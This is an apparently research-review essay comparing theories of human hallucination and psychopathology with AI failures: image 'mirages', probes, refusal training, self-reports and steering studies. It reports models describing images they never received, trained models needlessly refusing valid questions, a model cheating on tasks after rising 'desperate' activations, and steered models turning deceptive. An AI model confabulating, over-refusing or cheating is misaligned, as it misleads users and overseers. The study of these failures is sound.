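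In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) tried to narrow the options by simulation, looking for faults that would reproduce two well-replicated findings: people prone to hallucinations say more often that they heard a signal, and they are more confident when they are wrong. In their model, the odds that a signal is present are the odds the person expected multiplied by the odds from the senses. Suppose a noise in a subway station, taken alone, suggests a 30% chance that someone called your name. If you had expected a call with 50% probability, the estimate stays at 30%, but if you had expected one with 80% probability, it rises to 63%.

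Buck and colleagues represented a strong prior as slow learning, since people who trust their expectations should revise them little. Slow learning alone reproduced neither finding. This makes sense because the signal occurs half the time in the task, so someone who starts out expecting that has nothing to unlearn. The simulation reproduced both findings when they combined slow learning with an initial bias towards hearing a signal, which then persisted. A version of aberrant salience, with faster learning from good outcomes than from bad ones, raised confidence in false reports but not their frequency.

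Several other versions also passed, including one that learned more from the presence of a signal than from its absence. Standard listening tasks cannot distinguish the successful versions. When Buck and colleagues simulated answers using known settings, they could not reliably recover those settings from the answers.

Two studies from 2026 show that the source of an expectation and the type of task also matter. In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) played distorted words to 98 healthy people. Before each series, participants either typed their own guess or read one that supposedly came from a speech recogniser. Both kinds of guess were designed to be right half the time. People more prone to hallucinations held on longer to their own wrong guesses but benefited less from correct guesses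 on the screen. If they had overweighted priors in general, they would have relied more on both. Their behaviour resembles that of the models Ortega and colleagues studied, which took their own choices as evidence about the world.

Tarasi and Romei (2026), in *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, had 80 healthy adults detect faint circles and 62 others judge which way dots were moving. In both tasks, people with more psychosis-like experiences relied more on explicit cues about the likely answer and less on what was on the screen. The effects of the previous trial differed between tasks. In the detection task, these people showed less of the usual bias away from the previous stimulus, while in the motion task they were biased away from their own previous choice.

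### Describing an image that was never there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 200 questions about images, with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting and crowds. An answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (all from 2025), produced mirages on more than 60% of the questions on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

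Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. This instruction implies that an image is present, so part of the effect may come from accepting what the user says. The same models acknowledged missing images more often in the companies' chat applications than through the programming interfaces the researchers used.

A mirage can also be correct, which distinguishes it from an AI hallucination. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. To test how much a model could infer from the wording alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the larger models that were given the images, and it outscored radiologists by more than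 10% on average. Since it received no images, its success must have come from patterns in the questions and answers.

The models may use such patterns without mentioning them. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower than when they left the image out without saying so. They infer that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present. However, they did not examine its internal activity, and the instruction to guess could have lowered accuracy for other reasons.

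The invented medical images also showed disease more often than health. Gemini 3 Pro received 200 requests about each of five kinds of medical image. Each request falsely said an image was attached, and the model's diagnoses often included heart attacks and melanoma. The voices patients hear are often threatening too, but the mirages have a simpler explanation. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that people collect images because they show something noteworthy. If a model invents the most likely image for the question, a medical one will probably show disease.

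### Looking for mirages inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also ignore images that are present. They compared each answer a model gave with the image to one it gave without it. If the two answers were the same and similarly worded, they labelled the answer with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer with the image as not mirage-like. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these labels from a model's internal activations.

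On radiology questions, linear probes reached 75% accuracy for a small model called Ovis and 72% for a larger one from the Qwen family. A classifier given only the text of the answers reached 62% and 59%, so the activations contain information about mirages that the wording does not. The probes found no such signal in the part of the network that first processes the image, which suggests it arises later, in the language model.

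Probes that used the change in activations when the image was added reached 96–97%. This score is less impressive than it sounds because the labels already depended on how much adding the image changed the answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that two mechanisms produce mirages. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it builds an internal representation of an image that does not exist. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. The second mechanism would more closely resemble a human hallucination, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the tone experiment, where brain scans showed activity in regions that respond to real tones. A comparable test would train a probe to recognise, for example, pneumonia in real X-rays, then check whether it responds when the model describes pneumonia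 in an X-ray that was not provided.

### How much the evidence changes the answer

Ahmed and colleagues argue that mirages follow from ordinary training. A model learns to use images only as far as they improve its predictions, and a question's wording may already make the answer easy to predict. They prove that the best model that ignores images does worse in training than the best model that uses them by exactly the amount of information that images add to the questions. For a single question, that information is the divergence between the answers with and without the evidence:

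divergence = sum over answers of p(with evidence) × ln[p(with evidence) / p(without evidence)]

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each with a probability of 50% without the image. If the image raises one of them to 55%, the divergence is about 0.005 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the image raises it to 95%, the divergence is about 0.49 nats, roughly a hundred times as much. A model trained mostly on questions like the 55% case loses almost nothing by ignoring the image.

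Context uptake, a measure introduced in January 2026, applies this comparison to text. It is the divergence between a model's answers with and without a supplied document. If the document should settle a question but uptake is near zero, the model may have answered from its prior. However, uptake is also low when the document confirms an answer the model already gets right without it. High uptake shows that the document changed the answer, but the model could still have misread it. Detecting hallucinations therefore also requires checking whether the document supports the answer.

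### Training models to decline

Ordinary training data contain no examples of missing or mismatched images, so models never learn to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples by pairing each training question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. They trained the model to decline to answer in the last three cases, after an earlier stage that taught it to match questions with the right images.

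Across 15 configurations of ten models, the method cut mirage rates from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. These tests used black or wrong images, whereas Asadi and colleagues supplied no images. The AI judge counted more mirages than human raters did, so the true rates are probably lower.

But the trained models also declined to answer more questions about valid images. For one Qwen model, the rate of needless refusals rose from 2.6% before training to an average of 14.8% across four training runs, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0%. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the rate reached 44.3%, and accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The runs with the fewest mirages tended to have the most refusals, so part of the improvement came from models declining to answer more often. Zolkepli found the same trade-off with the Malay version of Whisper.

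In further experiments, training the Qwen model on valid images alone raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images to the training eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate for wrong images at 91.6%. The model had learned to recognise a black image, but not to check whether an image fits the question. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left the overall rate at 77.3%.

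### A check for familiar names

Researchers at Anthropic found a simple mechanism for monitoring knowledge in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, though some critics say language models have no such mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how they traced the effects that groups of internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, have on one another. When a user asks a question, features for "can't answer" are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers.

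The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. This intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that the features affect the answer.

The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked to name a paper written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not correctly name one of his papers.

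This finding contradicts the claim that models have no self-monitoring, but it shows only a limited form. The mechanism responds to the familiarity of a name, which does not reliably indicate whether the model has learned the particular fact. It is also not source monitoring. The error begins when the model wrongly proceeds to answer, and the prior then supplies the false content. Training that rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe, could plausibly make such failures more common, but the Anthropic study did not test this.

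### Strong priors, missing evidence and shortcuts

When a model describes an image it was never given (a "mirage"), its mistake is to answer at all. The mirage does not show that the model's prior is too strong. In the precision formula, missing evidence has zero precision, so the posterior equals the prior even when the prior is weak.

Wrong images are a better test because they provide evidence against the expected answer. Before the extra training, the Qwen model produced mirages on 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images of the same kind and 23.7% of unrelated ones. Contrary evidence seems to have reduced mirages but often didn't prevent them, as would be expected if the model had a strong prior.

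Asadi and colleagues also removed every test question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left questions whose wording was unhelpful or misleading. With the images restored, the models still answered 67–73% of the remaining general academic questions correctly, so images can override a bad guess based on wording. On questions about microscope images, they answered only 15–23% correctly, about what random guessing among five options would give. The wording may have outweighed the images, or the models may have been unable to interpret the images.

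The same ambiguity affects the experiments on people. As *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* notes, overly precise priors and down-weighted senses have the same effect, and ν cannot distinguish them because it is a ratio. Powers and colleagues found that voice-hearers were less sensitive to the tones, and Tarasi and Romei found reduced sensitivity in people with more psychosis-like experiences. Someone whose senses are less reliable should rely more on expectations, so none of these experiments, in people or models, can separate an overly strong prior from a reasonable response to poor evidence.

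## Clinical methods applied to AI models

In 2025 Anthropic set up an "AI psychiatry" team under Jack Lindsey, who had trained in theoretical neuroscience. Lindsey now leads an Anthropic team called Model Psych. According to Lindsey's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team studies the internal basis of introspection, personas and emotion in language models. It also monitors activity inside Anthropic's models for signs of deception. This work is closer to neuroscience than to a psychiatric consultation, because the researchers can measure the network directly and don't have to rely on its answers.

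Other work borrows more from clinical practice. Model Medicine and M-CARE, both from 2026, propose diagnostic categories and case reports for models. Wekenborg and colleagues, who want to use models to learn about people, proposed testing psychological treatments on language models before trying them on patients (described in Schulz and Scheuber, 2026, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*).

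A diagnosis is useful if it reveals something beyond the behaviour it names, such as a cause or a remedy. Sometimes a plain description does this better. Anthropic found what it calls "answer thrashing" in about 0.01% of training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview. The model set out to write one word, wrote another, noticed the mistake and made it again, often with expressions of anger or distress. Anthropic first blamed wrongly labelled training answers, then saw the same thing happen with variable names in code, and now suspects memorised sequences more generally. This suspected cause gives engineers something to look for, which they would not get from calling the behaviour a compulsion, as a clinician might.

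### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

Anthropic also asked an outside psychiatrist to assess Mythos Preview, and published the results in April 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version, in half-hour sessions three or four times a week. The sessions were grouped into blocks of four to six hours, each in a single context, with no memory carried over between blocks. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, in which the patient says whatever comes to mind and the therapist looks for hidden conflicts.

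The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with excellent contact with reality and no psychosis. The model's main concerns were aloneness and discontinuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a felt need to perform and earn its worth. It worried too much, monitored itself and was "hyper-attuned" to the therapist's every word. This attunement is a reason for caution about the other observations, because a model that follows its listener so closely may supply what a therapist is looking for.

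To compare models, the psychiatrist wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts meant to provoke eight psychological defences, such as denial and projection, and added 75 control prompts. Another Claude model scored the answers and found defences in 2% of Mythos Preview's responses, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% for the much older Opus 4. The most common defence was intellectualisation, which means thinking hard to avoid an uncomfortable feeling. Scoring a response this way assumes that the model has a feeling to avoid. The decline could also mean only that newer models write less evasively.

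Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory but draws predictions from it, including that the model will perform well while carrying distress rooted in fear of failure. Anthropic's later *System Cards* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) contain no comparable assessment in their sections on model welfare.

### Questionnaires for chatbots

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated four chatbots as therapy patients. They asked the chatbots open questions from a list for therapists, then gave them psychiatric questionnaires. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini cooperated, but Claude repeatedly declined the role and said that it had no feelings to report. Gemini compared the training that rewards preferred answers to "strict parents", and described tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour as "gaslighting on an industrial scale".

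The scores depended heavily on how the researchers presented the questions. On a worry scale from 16 to 80, one version of ChatGPT scored 80 when given the questions one at a time and 16 when given them all together. ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire and gave healthy answers. Gemini often recognised it too, but its best model still scored 80.

In a later experiment, the researchers asked the same questions but varied the interviewer's manner. Each of the 100 sessions ended with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale scored out of 21, on which 10 or more counts as at least moderate anxiety in a person.

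| Interviewer's manner | Mean score | At least moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declines emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

The models named the questionnaire in every session, so recognising it cannot explain the difference in their scores. A nervous patient may say more to a kind interviewer, but these scores went from almost no anxiety to moderate anxiety when the interviewer's manner changed.

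Khadangi and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models are doing more than playing a role. The same themes of training, evaluation and constraint appeared when each question began a new conversation and when the setting was a performance review. The themes also persisted after the interviewer contradicted the model's story, although the researchers acknowledge that the correction mentioned training and punishment and may have prompted more talk of them. The researchers conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", but do not claim that the models suffer.

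The stable part, however, is mostly the subject matter. A chatbot describing itself has few true facts to draw on, and many of them concern its training and its limits. Shame, the part that resembled a psychiatric symptom, changed with the role. When the researchers told the models to describe themselves in the third person and without emotion, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while 60% still mentioned training.

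### Why self-reports are weak evidence

When someone says they are anxious, the anxiety is usually one of the causes of the statement, although people can misreport their feelings too. A language model is trained on text that includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and patients' own accounts, so it can give an anxious person's answers simply because those words are likely to come next. Later training also shapes how the model talks about itself.

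On the persona account, the model plays a character it has learned from text, and its self-reports describe that character. When the questioner sounds like a warm therapist, the model plays a client who opens up, and when the questioner sounds like a neutral interviewer, it plays a technical assistant. This would explain the anxiety scores even if the model has no lasting state for the questionnaire to measure. The character can still matter in practice, because it also influences what the model does.

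Ben-Zion and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell after a relaxation exercise. To test how far training text alone could explain this, Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. None recognised the study, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The original result therefore cannot show whether a model is anxious or is continuing a familiar kind of text. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell more after relaxation than any of the three models had predicted. They regard this as a reason to examine that model's internals, not as evidence that it had been anxious.

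Researchers can also compare a model's statements with its behavior. The research group Eleos AI, which interviewed Mythos Preview for Anthropic, found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to state a preference for creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

Researchers can also check a model's internal activity. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, a software tool returned no output and Mythos Preview tried 847 times to work around the problem. Activity along a direction associated with the concept "desperate" rose gradually over the attempts. In some other cases, this activity rose before the model cheated on a task, so it might serve as a warning sign. It is unclear whether the activity reflects a feeling, since a model may also need to represent desperation to write about someone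 else's.

Models now raise doubts about their own self-reports. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against its internal states. Mythos 5.1 often told Anthropic that its positive answers might result only from its training. The checks Mythos 5 requested are sensible, but both models' statements are also self-reports and may be unreliable too.

### Confident errors as delusions

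A definition based on errors avoids some of these difficulties, because researchers can check the answers. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) define a delusion as a wrong answer in which the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in its correct answers to the same set of questions. They measured confidence in several ways, including the probability the model assigned to its answer, how often it repeated the answer, and the confidence it stated.

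The tests covered open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, using general-knowledge questions. The share of errors classed as delusions varied greatly with the measure, from 20.8% to 77.8% for one small Qwen model. The high figures are partly due to the threshold, which is the average confidence for correct answers. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, roughly half of all errors would exceed that threshold, and the proportion could be higher still if a model reported near-certainty about almost everything.

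Delusions were harder to correct than the models' other errors. When a prompt encouraged the models to refuse questions they could not answer, they refused the questions that had produced delusions less often than those that had produced other errors. The same happened after the researchers trained them to replace wrong answers with "I don't know". When asked to reconsider, the models also kept their delusions more often than their other errors. But a request to reconsider contains no new evidence, and a model should be less ready to abandon an answer when it is more confident in it.

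Supplying evidence had a much larger effect. When the researchers gave a Llama model 20 relevant passages for each question, delusions fell from 7.3% of its answers to 2.6% and other errors fell from 21.5% to 6.9%, both drops of about two-thirds. Most of the model's delusions were therefore unlike psychiatric delusions, which persist despite contrary evidence.

Xu and colleagues also looked for causes by training models on facts about fictional entities. False facts produced more delusions when they agreed with one another than when they were scattered. Delusions appeared even without false facts, and for each one the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions with the same answer. Removing the most similar of these questions raised accuracy from 93.2% to 96.2% and cut the share of errors that were delusions from 9.9% to 3.8%.

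In terms of the precision formula, the model had learned a strong but mistaken prior. "Confident error" describes this as well as "delusion" does, and "delusion" wrongly implies that evidence will not help. The category is still useful in practice, because software that checks for uncertain answers will miss these errors.

### Inducing depression and mania

In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) try to find a disorder inside language models. They start from the network theory of mental disorder, which holds that symptoms cause one another. For example, guilt may lead to low mood and low mood to hopelessness, which makes the guilt worse. The loop can continue even after the original cause has gone. They chose this theory because it can apply to a machine without assuming that the machine has a body or feelings.

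They tested 12 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families for 12 symptoms, arranged in six pairs of opposites:

| Depression | Mania |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Manic mood |
| Low self-esteem | Grandiosity |
| Negative bias | Positive bias |
| Guilt | Lack of remorse |
| Risk-aversion | Risk-seeking |
| Self-harm | Hostility |

For each model, they trained a second network on sentences labelled with the symptoms they expressed. This one network covered all 12 symptoms and gave each its own direction in the model's activations. The researchers could then measure how active a symptom was, or increase it by steering, which means adding its direction to the activations as the model writes:

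new activation = activation + λ × (length of activation / length of direction) × direction

The number λ sets the strength. If it is 0.2, the added part is a fifth as long as the original activation.

The main experiment had 50 steps. At each step, the model answered the same 30 questions about its symptoms. When it answered a question, it could see its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one. The researchers steered one symptom during the first 25 steps and then stopped.

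Lee and colleagues mainly report results for Qwen3-32B. Steering one symptom of depression activated others, and the same happened with mania. Links between depressive and manic symptoms were weaker and mostly negative. Many symptoms remained active through the 25 steps without steering. In larger models, the symptoms were more active at step 50 and the links between them were denser.

A simple possible explanation for the persistence is that, when the steering stopped, the model's context still contained 29 answers it had written under steering. It could not copy its last answer to a question, but it could continue in the same gloomy tone, and its new answers then became context for the next step. This resembles the feedback that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own output as evidence about the world. Such a loop could fit the network theory, but it depends on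 the text of the conversation, so starting a new one should end it.

Steering also changed the models' decisions. In one simulation, the steered model received a request for help from another model and could help, apologise, avoid the request, tell a white lie or criticise. In a second, two models collected resources and could invest or raid. Steering towards negative bias made the model less helpful and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant. These results are stronger evidence than a questionnaire score because they involve choices.

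To test resistance, the researchers used prompts that activated either one symptom or several, then told the model to respond normally. The symptoms subsided less when several were active, even after controlling for the overall strength of the activation. With one active, a model replied, "I do not experience self-esteem", but with several it continued to call itself unworthy. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but having several active symptoms increased their resistance more. In most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, symptoms subsided more when several were active.

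### Pattern matching, personas and coherence

One of three objections that Lee and colleagues answer is that the models merely match patterns in their training text. They reply that this is partly true, but that the mechanism producing the patterns may correspond to one in people. That is possible, but the experiment does not establish it. Writing about depression often mentions guilt, low mood and low self-esteem together, so a model that had learned only these associations should also link them.

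They dismiss the persona explanation as too vague to test. On this explanation, steering a model towards guilt may call up a depressed character whose other symptoms come with it, and a more fully drawn character may be harder to drop. Schulz and Scheuber, however, propose two tests. Researchers could tell an unsteered copy of the model to act as a depressed character and see whether it behaves like the steered one, or they could find the internal feature tied to the character and remove it.

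The last objection is that models are just staying coherent. Lee and colleagues reply that a prompt with one symptom is more coherent than a prompt with several, so coherence should have produced more resistance when the prompt had only one. But symptoms that usually occur together may form a more coherent picture than any of them alone. The size trend does not settle the question, because larger models may be better at maintaining such a picture.

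None of this tests the theories of psychosis or shows whether a model weighs evidence with the wrong precision. Lee and colleagues did not include delusions or hallucinations (grandiosity was perhaps the closest), and they left out faulty processes such as impaired attention.

### Three criteria for a machine model of a disorder

Schulz and Scheuber set out three criteria that researchers would have to meet before psychiatrists could learn about a process in people from a state in a machine. They had language models rate 43 published studies against these criteria, and none met all three.

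To meet the cause criterion, researchers must compare the machine with an identical copy that did not have the experience, show that an ability or a pattern of choices changed, and record how long the change lasted. Lee and colleagues come close. They compared steered and unsteered versions of the same model and found different choices, but they measured persistence only while the earlier answers were still in view. The psychiatrist who assessed Mythos Preview did not induce a state and had no identical copy to compare it with. The other Claude models that took the test of defences differed from it in much more than one experience.

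To meet the alternatives criterion, researchers must rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people, above all that the model is extrapolating from its training text. Steering helps because the steered and unsteered models can receive the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain a difference between them. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, this applies only to the first step. After that, the models read different answers, and the test of resistance used different prompts from the start. The persona explanation also remains open, particularly since the researchers derived their steering directions from sentences that expressed the symptoms. The psychiatrist's assessment does less to rule out alternatives. Other models might well predict that an AI in therapy would talk about discontinuity and having to earn its worth, and Anthropic does not report checking whether they do.

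The correspondence criterion requires the state to match one theory of the human condition better than its rivals in an experiment where the theories make different predictions. Schulz and Scheuber's example is learned helplessness. Researchers, including Montague and colleagues, long explained it as a learned expectation that actions change little. A rival theory held that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals learn control. Amat and colleagues tested the two theories by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats learned to stop shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to stop the shocks, but in a new task the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This result and later work persuaded two leading proponents of the original theory that passivity is the default.

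Anthropic does not claim this kind of correspondence. According to its card, the psychiatrist used psychodynamic concepts to interpret the sessions, not as evidence that the model works as people do. Lee and colleagues name a theory and test several of its predictions, but they do not test it against a rival, such as the view that a single underlying condition produces all the symptoms of depression. One way to distinguish the two theories would be to steer a model into depression, stop steering, and then hold guilt at zero. If guilt is a necessary part of the loop, the other symptoms should fade, but if all the symptoms share a single cause, the others should continue.
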